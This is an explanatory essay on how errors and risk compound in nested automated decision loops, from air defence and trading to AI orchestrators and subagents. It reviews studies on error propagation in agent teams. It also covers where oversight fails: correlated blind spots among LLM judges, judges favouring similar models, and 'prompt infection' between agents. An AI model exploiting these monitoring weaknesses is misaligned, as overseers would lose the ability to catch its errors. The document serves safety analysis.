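# How risk compounds when automated decision loops are nested inside one another

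## What nested decision loops are and what it means for their risk to compound

A decision loop is a repeated cycle of observing a situation, deciding what to do, acting, and observing the result. Many automated systems stack these loops in levels. A fast inner loop acts, and an outer loop, usually slower, sets its goals or limits, checks what it has done and corrects it. Examples include AI agents that hand out work to other agents, trading algorithms that run under risk limits and exchange halts, and air-defence missiles under a chain of command. Designers add outer loops because supervision catches mistakes. But an outer loop also introduces delay, filtered information and its own mistakes, which pass down to every loop beneath it. Whether adding a level makes a system safer therefore depends on how errors and delays move between levels.

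The best-known model of a single decision loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had fighter pilots in mind. As Daniels (2021) summarises it in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, the pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, and whoever completes the cycle faster can dominate the opponent. Daniels doubts that the model scales, because once several operators run their own loops at different paces, Boyd's closed loop becomes an open system of dependent parts with more vulnerable points.

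### Four properties of a loop, and what a second loop changes

A loop's cycle time, delay and gain all matter. Cycle time is how long the loop takes to complete one full pass. Delay is the lag between a change in the world and the loop's effective response, and it can be much longer than a cycle. For example, a controller may act every second on readings that are a minute old. Gain is how strongly the loop reacts to a given deviation. A heating system that doubles its output when a room is one degree too cold has a higher gain than one that raises it by a tenth.

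The fourth property is authority, meaning what the loop may do without approval. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked degrees of authority on a ten-step scale, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces for air defence. At the first step, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the operator vetoes in time, and at the tenth, it acts and ignores the operator.

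Suppose an outer loop supervises an inner loop and checks it once every ten inner cycles, a speed ratio of ten. A fault that starts just after a check runs for ten cycles before the outer loop can detect it, and a fault that starts at a random moment runs for five on average. The intervention delay is the total time needed to detect the fault, decide on a stop and carry it out.

The outer loop also gets less information than the inner loops. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. This spares the supervising agent excess detail, but it also hides any error that the summary omits. Because the outer loop acts by changing goals, the inner loops will carry out a mistaken goal as efficiently as a sound one. If the outer loop directs twenty inner loops (a fan-out of twenty), one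 bad instruction can cause twenty jobs to go wrong. A correction that is both late and strong can make the whole system oscillate.

However, unlike an inner loop, the outer loop can compare results across several inner loops, reassess the goal itself, and stop the work.

### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied this arrangement under the name supervisory control since the 1960s. According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan came to it through space flight, where signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft and nobody on the ground can steer it directly. He proposed that people set the goals and an on-board computer handle moment-to-moment control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition, in which human operators set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it,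 while the computer closes its own control loop through sensors and effectors. A broader definition also covers computers that only translate commands or condense data, without feedback of their own. In those systems, the only full loop runs through the person. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides the machine side into one computer that deals with the human and one or more others that run the task, typically with a time delay or a limit on how much information can pass between them. The supervisor's own work also has levels. Monitoring and making small adjustments form a short loop, intervening and giving new instructions form a longer one, and learning from experience to plan better forms the longest.

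### Three stacks and their speeds

In a typical stack of AI agents, an orchestrator divides a task and checks the results, subagents each carry out one part, and a person supervises the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the duration three months earlier. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds that each user instruction sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. If a person looks only when the agent stops, the speed ratio is therefore about ten actions per check on average, with about five in typical sessions with novices and about twelve with experts.

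That ratio depends partly on the user's choices. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which brings the ratio down to one. Anthropic found that new users turn this check off in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience turn it off in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have replaced approval of every step with occasional intervention, which works only if they notice problems in time.

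In electronic trading, the inner loop is an algorithm that reads prices and sends orders within microseconds or milliseconds. The firm's automatic risk checks form an outer loop that screens each order almost as fast. Other outer loops are slower. Staff take longer to switch the algorithm off, exchange halts last minutes, and a regulator takes months or years to investigate and change a rule.

Air defence has a similar hierarchy. A fire-control computer tracks a target and updates its aim, a battery crew approves or vetoes, and higher command assigns targets and sets the rules of engagement. The designers of Patriot, an American missile system that entered service in the early 1980s, moved part of the decision to engage into the weapon. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it.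 They also report that Patriot engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks.

| Level | AI agents | Trading | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One step of a subagent: seconds | Algorithm: microseconds to milliseconds | Fire control: fractions of a second to seconds |
| First supervisor | Orchestrator: seconds to many minutes | Firm's automatic checks: microseconds; its staff: seconds to minutes | Battery crew: seconds to minutes |
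| Second supervisor | Human user: under a minute to an hour | Exchange halts: seconds to trigger, minutes to run | Higher command: minutes to hours |
| Third supervisor | | Regulator: months to years | |

Apart from the user's row for AI agents, these cycle times are rough orders of magnitude and not measurements.

Stacks differ in shape as well as speed, and some stacks of AI agents are now very wide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The fan-out was 999, but the nesting depth, the number of levels between the top supervisor and the action, was only two. A classifier also checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, much as a trading firm screens its orders.

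Other designs allow deeper nesting. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows subagents to create further subagents down to a depth of five, with up to five active children each. A full tree at those settings would hold 3,905 subagents, 3,125 of them at the bottom, although a separate limit lets only eight run at once. OpenAI's programming interface for multi-agent runs has no fixed depth limit and by default allows three subagents to be active at a time. Its coding agent Codex allows only one level of subagents and six open threads by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

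### When growth is superlinear

Expected harm grows superlinearly with a cause when doubling that cause more than doubles the harm. A claim of superlinear growth is meaningless without a specified cause, because harm in the same system can grow linearly with one cause and superlinearly with another.

Delay can increase damage linearly or exponentially. If a faulty algorithm loses a fixed sum every second, stopping it twice as late doubles the loss. If the damage instead doubles every minute, stopping after ten minutes leaves 32 times as much damage as stopping after five. With fan-out, the damage grows linearly with the number of inner loops if each one spoils only its own task. If the loops interfere with one another, any pair can clash, and the number of pairs rises from 45 for ten loops to 190 for twenty.

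Adding levels can increase or reduce error. If every level passes on 1.2 units of error for each unit it receives, four levels roughly double the error and eight levels more than quadruple it. If every level passes on 0.8 units, eight levels remove about five-sixths of the error. Load, the fourth candidate, is most harmful near full capacity. In the standard textbook model of a queue with one server and random arrivals, a supervisor who is busy 45% of the time takes 1.8 times the average handling time to clear a case, including the wait, and one who is busy 90% of the time takes ten times the average.

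Expected harm depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it does, and the two can scale differently. Suppose each part of a system fails with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one part fails is 9.6% for ten parts, 18.2% for twenty, which is slightly less than double, and 63% for a hundred. This probability can never grow faster than the number of parts, because it flattens out as it approaches certainty. But the chance that two or more parts fail together rises almost fourfold, from 0.43% for ten parts to 1.7% for twenty. If a system can tolerate any single fault but not two at once, its probability of failure can therefore grow faster than its number of parts.

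Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 of 30 agents running on the same model chose the same name for their branch of a shared code project. If thirty agents each have a 1% chance of making a particular bad decision, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.3 whether they err independently or all at once. But all thirty fail together one time in a hundred if they always err together, and practically never if they err independently. Expected harm is the same in both cases only if thirty simultaneous failures do exactly thirty times the damage of one. They do more when they overwhelm the supervisor or exhaust a shared reserve.

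### Perrow's normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two conditions he named. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. In tightly coupled loops, a fault spreads in less time than the intervention delay. Where both conditions hold, small failures combine and escalate before the operators understand what is happening.

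Perrow's argument applies to added supervision because he held that warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. One of his cases is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. He also argued that tight coupling requires central authority and strict obedience, while complexity requires local discretion, and that an organisation cannot fully have both.

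Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others replied that some organisations do manage it. They studied what they call high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with few disasters: aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and fire-fighting teams. They credited shared priorities that put safety alongside performance, operations that are both centralised and decentralised, constant learning from near misses, and ample redundancy.

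Dulac and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability school. They argue that the school's examples, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. In peacetime a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. They also argue that Perrow considered only redundancy as a remedy and overlooked interlocks, simpler designs and deliberate decoupling, which can make a system safer without making it more complicated. Their objection to the high-reliability school is strong on whether accidents are inevitable, since the safe record of a loosely coupled system cannot refute a claim about tightly coupled ones. But it also supports the case for prevention, since coupling is partly a choice if air traffic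 control is safe because people designed slack into it. A supervisory level adds this kind of slack if it holds an action until someone has checked it, but one that adds another alarm may only add to the confusion.

Perrow's two conditions can't be used to calculate how fast risk grows. They have no units, and he gave no formula relating them to an accident rate. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the character of the system, and he allowed that they may be rare. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health-care readers, describes his view as a major accident becoming "more rather than less probable over time", but doesn't give a rate. The conditions also don't measure nesting depth. A trading system with two levels can be more tightly coupled than a bureaucracy with six.

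Sheridan and Hennessy came closer to the causes that matter for nested loops. They conjectured that a greater difference in levels, a wider span of control and a longer time constant all make it more likely that an inappropriate action will lead to a loss of control, unless subordinates exercise local control by interpreting the commands they receive. The conjecture covers depth, fan-out and delay, with an exception for capable inner loops, but it too gives only the direction of each effect and not its size. Whether another level multiplies errors or removes them depends on how much error each level passes on for each unit of error it receives.

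## How errors grow or shrink as they pass between levels

If each of a task's n steps fails independently with probability p, and one failed step spoils the whole task, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. As with the independent parts considered earlier, doubling the number of steps never more than doubles the risk. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a task of 100 steps fails 9.5% of the time and one of 200 steps fails 18.1% of the time. When people say that errors "compound" over a long task, they are usually referring to this formula. Although the probability of success shrinks geometrically, the risk of failure grows linearly at first and more slowly later.

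The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can handle. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an agent with step accuracy a can complete a task of up to about ln(s)/ln(a) steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, the limit is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

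Expected harm can still grow faster than the probability of failure if failures do more harm in longer tasks. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing and any failure wastes all the work, the expected waste is 9.5 steps for a 100-step task and 36 for a 200-step task, almost four times as much. Checks during the task limit this, because a failure then wastes only the work done since the last check.

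### Sources of superlinear growth

Depth can multiply the number of steps. If every agent splits its work into b subtasks, there are b^d subtasks at depth d. With five subtasks per agent and one step in each, a depth of two gives 25 steps and a depth of four gives 625. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, the probability of failure rises from 2.5% to 46%, so doubling the depth makes failure about nineteen times as likely. The chain formula still holds, and risk still grows no faster than the number of steps, but the number of steps grows geometrically with depth. This happens only if deeper nesting adds work. If an orchestrator divides a 500-step job among twenty subagents, there are still 500 steps to get right, plus the handovers.

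A bad instruction from the top spreads in the same way. If an orchestrator misstates the goal and every agent passes the mistake on to five others, it reaches five agents at the first level down and 625 at the fourth. In this simple example, each extra level multiplies the number of agents reached at the bottom by five, while doubling the fan-out at one level only doubles it. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, call this kind of spread "prompt infection", in which one model's output contains a directive or bias and the next model accepts it as valid input. Their account is conceptual and includes no measured rates.

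Errors in a single chain can also grow faster than linearly if the error rate rises after earlier errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a rise in 2,518 recorded runs by AI agents, using labels that marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

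But a jump in the error rate after an error isn't enough to make growth superlinear. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, errors come in clusters that average 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, and the share of wrong steps settles at about 5% and 11% respectively. A run twice as long then contains about twice as many errors. For superlinear growth, the error rate must keep climbing as the run goes on. The jump may also overstate how much one error causes the next, because hard tasks and weak agents produce many errors in the same run, and such runs supply a large share of the steps that follow an error.

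### The amplification factor

Suppose an error entering a level would spoil s tasks without a check, and the check there misses a share m of those spoiled tasks. The amplification factor is A = s × m, so one error becomes A errors after one level and A^d after d levels.

Suppose each mistake spreads to five tasks at the next level. If checks miss 30% of the resulting errors, the average number of errors is multiplied by 1.5 at each level, so one mistake becomes about five after four levels. If they miss 10%, the average halves at each level and falls to one-sixteenth of an error after four. Errors shrink on average whenever the fraction missed is less than one divided by the number of tasks each mistake reaches. For a mistake that reaches twenty subagents, the checks must therefore catch more than 95% of the resulting errors.

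Every level also adds errors of its own. If each level adds one error on average, the average number at the bottom is 1 + A + A² and so on, with one term for each level.

| Levels | Errors at A = 0.5 | Errors at A = 1 | Errors at A = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 49 |

Suppose each error causes an average of A errors at the next level. If A is below one, the total number of errors resulting from one initial error, including that error, never exceeds 1/(1 − A) on average, however many levels there are. If A is exactly one, the total grows linearly with the number of levels. If A is above one, the total grows geometrically until every task is affected. A is usually larger on the way down than on the way up, because an instruction can reach every subagent while a subagent's wrong result reaches only one orchestrator. That changes if the orchestrator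 builds the result into its next instructions.

The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied give a rough idea of m. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software-engineering runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. The software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes, which their own reasoning missed in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable feedback to confirm a fix. If every unrecovered mistake counts as a miss, m is 0.28 in software engineering and 0.81 in computer use. Errors would then die out in software engineering with a spread of up to three, but grow in computer use with a spread of two. For a computer-checked proof, like the one that the team of 1,000 agents reproduced, m is close to zero because the proof checker rejects invalid steps.

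Checking can make a job with many parts much more likely to succeed. Suppose an orchestrator hands out 20 subtasks of 25 steps each, with an error rate of 0.1% per step. Each subtask fails 2.5% of the time, and all 20 succeed 61% of the time. If the orchestrator catches and repairs 80% of the failed subtasks, the job succeeds 91% of the time. If it catches only 30%, the job succeeds 71% of the time. These figures assume that every repair works and that the orchestrator leaves sound work alone. If it catches 80% of the failures but also spoils 2% of the sound subtasks, the success rate falls back to 61%, the same as with no checking.

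A catch rate of 30% is realistic. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best result was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. Recognising that a run has failed is easier than finding the exact step, so an orchestrator that just orders the subtask again may catch more than 30%. But the models were also biased when judging whether a run had failed, with some flagging sound runs and others missing real failures.

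The same study also provides evidence for adding a check. The researchers trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, to judge runs step by step, and used it to choose the best of several runs at the same task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, which removed almost half of the failures. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, it rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

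### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The chain formula assumes that p stays the same throughout. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long people need for them and measures how often AI agents succeed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it hasn't already failed, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, and its half-life would be the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

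Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length for 80% success should be 0.32 times the length for 50% success, and the length for 99% success only about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that the model fits because long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents recover poorly from mistakes, but he called the fit only suggestive. He also noticed that human success fell more slowly than the model predicts. It was still above 20% for twelve-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 6% or so.

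In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A newer analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the accumulated hazard grows as task length to the power k. The hazard is constant if k is one, falls during the task if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the accumulated hazard by only about 1.5, so risk would grow even more slowly than in the simple chain. Ord also warned that METR's curve fits about equally well but predicts a task length for 99% success twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does. The data therefore provide little evidence about high reliability.

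A more basic problem with reading k as a change within a task is that the average risk can fall even when the risk of each task stays constant. Suppose half of the tasks carry a risk of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, nearly all the runs still going are on the easier tasks, so the average risk has fallen to about 1.5%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's set only a lower limit on k within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, close to the value that had changed Ord's mind.

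Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate differences between tasks from changes within one. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data on repeated attempts that the hazard, the rate of failure among attempts that have not yet failed, falls as a task proceeds. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data release and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. But this interpretation holds only if the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task.

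Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, with eight attempts at each of 100 problems per length. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The longer task failed in at least 28% of attempts, compared with 13% for the shorter one. This is direct evidence of superlinear growth, because doubling the task's length more than doubled the risk of failure, even without counting errors in the second half. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. The longer list of numbers in the prompt was the main cause of the drop for Qwen3-8B and accounted for about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The result comes from one artificial type of task, and agents may behave differently on real work.

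It also suggests a benefit of nesting. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Dividing a long job among subagents can therefore reduce the error rate per step, as long as someone checks what each subagent passes to the next. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar result for puzzles and algorithmic tasks. Isolating each step made long runs more reliable than just shortening the context did, and looking a few steps ahead helped correct the remaining errors.

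### Self-conditioning

An agent's record of its own mistakes can also raise its error rate. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

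Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models' accuracy on individual turns was falling because the conversation grew longer or because it contained earlier errors. They rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy still fell somewhat, but the largest models almost entirely avoided this loss. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

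Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the conversation also helped, but asking the model to verify its answers did not fully solve the problem. A subagent that starts with a fresh context should therefore be protected from its orchestrator's past errors, except any passed on in its instructions.

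With thinking, models could also carry out far more steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

On harder problems, earlier errors still cause trouble. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors were structurally similar to the old ones. Neither external feedback nor successful self-verification removed the effect.

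*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the conversation can mislead even models that are initially confident of their answers. The study ran each spatial reasoning problem 50 times and compared accuracy with and without two earlier mistakes in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem without the mistakes barely predicted accuracy with them (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), so the problems they did best on without the mistakes were more likely to remain their best with them. These correlations do not show how far accuracy fell.

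Newer models fail less often at any given task length. A forum post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that the task length at which METR's agents succeed half the time is growing about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. If the chance of failure per unit of task length stays constant throughout a task, the error rate falls tenfold each year. Fewer new errors then enter at each level, but the amplification factor falls only if mistakes spread less widely or checks miss fewer of them.

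### Why similar checkers miss the same errors

The obvious way to reduce m is to add a second check. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same errors. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss an error with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to analyse pairs of AI models that check the same claims. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they together miss 5.5%, because the second check catches only 45% of what the first missed, instead of 90%. The amplification factor stays below one for a spread of up to ten with one such check, eighteen with two correlated checks, and a hundred with two independent checks. When several safeguards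 fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on the HuggingFace questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

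The random baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This overestimate hardly matters for a checker, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead both the worker and the judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

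*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They measured similarity as how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on a multiple-choice version. The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that mistakes became more similar as capability increased.

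*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two such judges are each 92% accurate, the formula above implies that both are wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 8% for one judge alone. The second judge still catches about 40% of the first one's errors, but an independent judge would catch far more.

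Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. Hossain and colleagues calculate that a panel of n judges is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller open models, each given two different prompts. With a correlation of 0.21, it was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. As a panel grows, its equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited panel with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to fewer than two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also points out that an error shared by the whole panel causes no disagreement that could reveal it.

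Choosing less similar models helps only up to a point, because a less similar model may make more errors of its own. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and combining them made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models as pairs of checkers on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

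A more capable checker can help if it is much stronger than the model it checks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised answers with and without user feedback, and a judge had to pick the revision that had benefited from the feedback. The small model Qwen3-8B picked correctly in 67.6% of cases when judging its own revisions, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro picked correctly in 80.8% of the same cases. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 54.6% of the time, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash judging itself.

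Giving a checker different information can do more to catch errors than using a different model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that was given only an answer and found no error in three attempts, because the error was visible only when the answer was compared with a passage the judge had not received. An orchestrator that reads only its subagents' summaries has the same problem, and so does any second model that reads the same summaries. A test that runs the code, or a checker with access to the original source, can catch errors that don't show in the summaries.

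## Error propagation measured in teams of AI agents

An extra nested loop multiplies errors when mistakes spread faster than its checks catch them. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this in teams of AI agents, either by comparing a team with a single agent or by planting one error and tracking how far it spreads. They define amplification differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

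### Single agents compared with teams

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 configurations, each combining one of nine language models, one of six benchmarks and one of five ways of organising the work. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A single agent served as the baseline. In independent teams, three agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directed three subagents through up to five rounds. In decentralised teams, three agents debated for three rounds. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange between subagents. Every type of team had the same prompts, tools and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per trial.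 This isolates the effect of organisation but leaves each team member fewer tokens to reason with than a single agent has.

Kim and colleagues define a task-level amplification factor as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. A factor below one means the team fails less often. The table gives success rates averaged across models and the factors calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Success: single agent | Success: independent team | Success: central orchestrator | Factor: independent team | Factor: central orchestrator |
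|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

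The same orchestrator design cut failures by over two-fifths in financial analysis but raised them by two-thirds in planning. Judging from the recorded runs, this is probably because the financial work was easier to divide. A financial question can be split into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three subagents can research at once. Crafting an item in Minecraft, a planning task, takes a recipe search, a move and a crafting step, in that order. The orchestrator still assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the messages used up the budget.

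The orchestrator did better than the independent team on five of the six benchmarks, so central checking appears to help once the work has been divided. On some tasks, but not all, this help outweighs the drawbacks of dividing the work. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench results are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks and its success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

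### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 mean

Kim and colleagues also report a second set of amplification factors, with much higher values: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator, with a single agent set at 1.0. They describe these "trace-level" factors as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, estimated from the tokens in recorded runs. They give no formula, so other researchers can't recalculate the factors from the description.

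These factors can't be ratios of failure probabilities. The single agents failed about 53% of the time, and even 4.4 times that rate would exceed 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which quotes both figures, proves that if agents fail independently and one failure spoils the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. For three agents, the ratio is 2.97 if each fails 1% of the time and only about 1.7 if each fails 53% of the time.

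The description also fits the independent teams poorly. Their agents exchange no messages, and the paper's own error classification shows no coordination failures for them, yet they have the highest factor. When Kim and colleagues counted factual errors instead, independent teams made 4.6% more than single agents, while teams with some form of mutual checking made 22.7% fewer on average.

The figures therefore support a ranking, with unchecked parallel work the worst and central coordination the best. They don't show that errors multiply seventeenfold without supervision, or that an orchestrator removes three-quarters of them. Kim and colleagues compare whole teams with a single agent and never measure what one level passes to the next, so the figures aren't amplification factors for a single level either.

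### How well the statistics hold up

To explain the differences between configurations, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 terms, including model capability, the number of tools and the trace-level factor. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit. A regression that used only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together, including error amplification, improved the predictions very little.

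The trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66). The way it was measured may explain this. The regression used one fixed value for each type of team on all six benchmarks, so the factor couldn't reflect how errors spread in a particular task, such as financial analysis or Minecraft planning.

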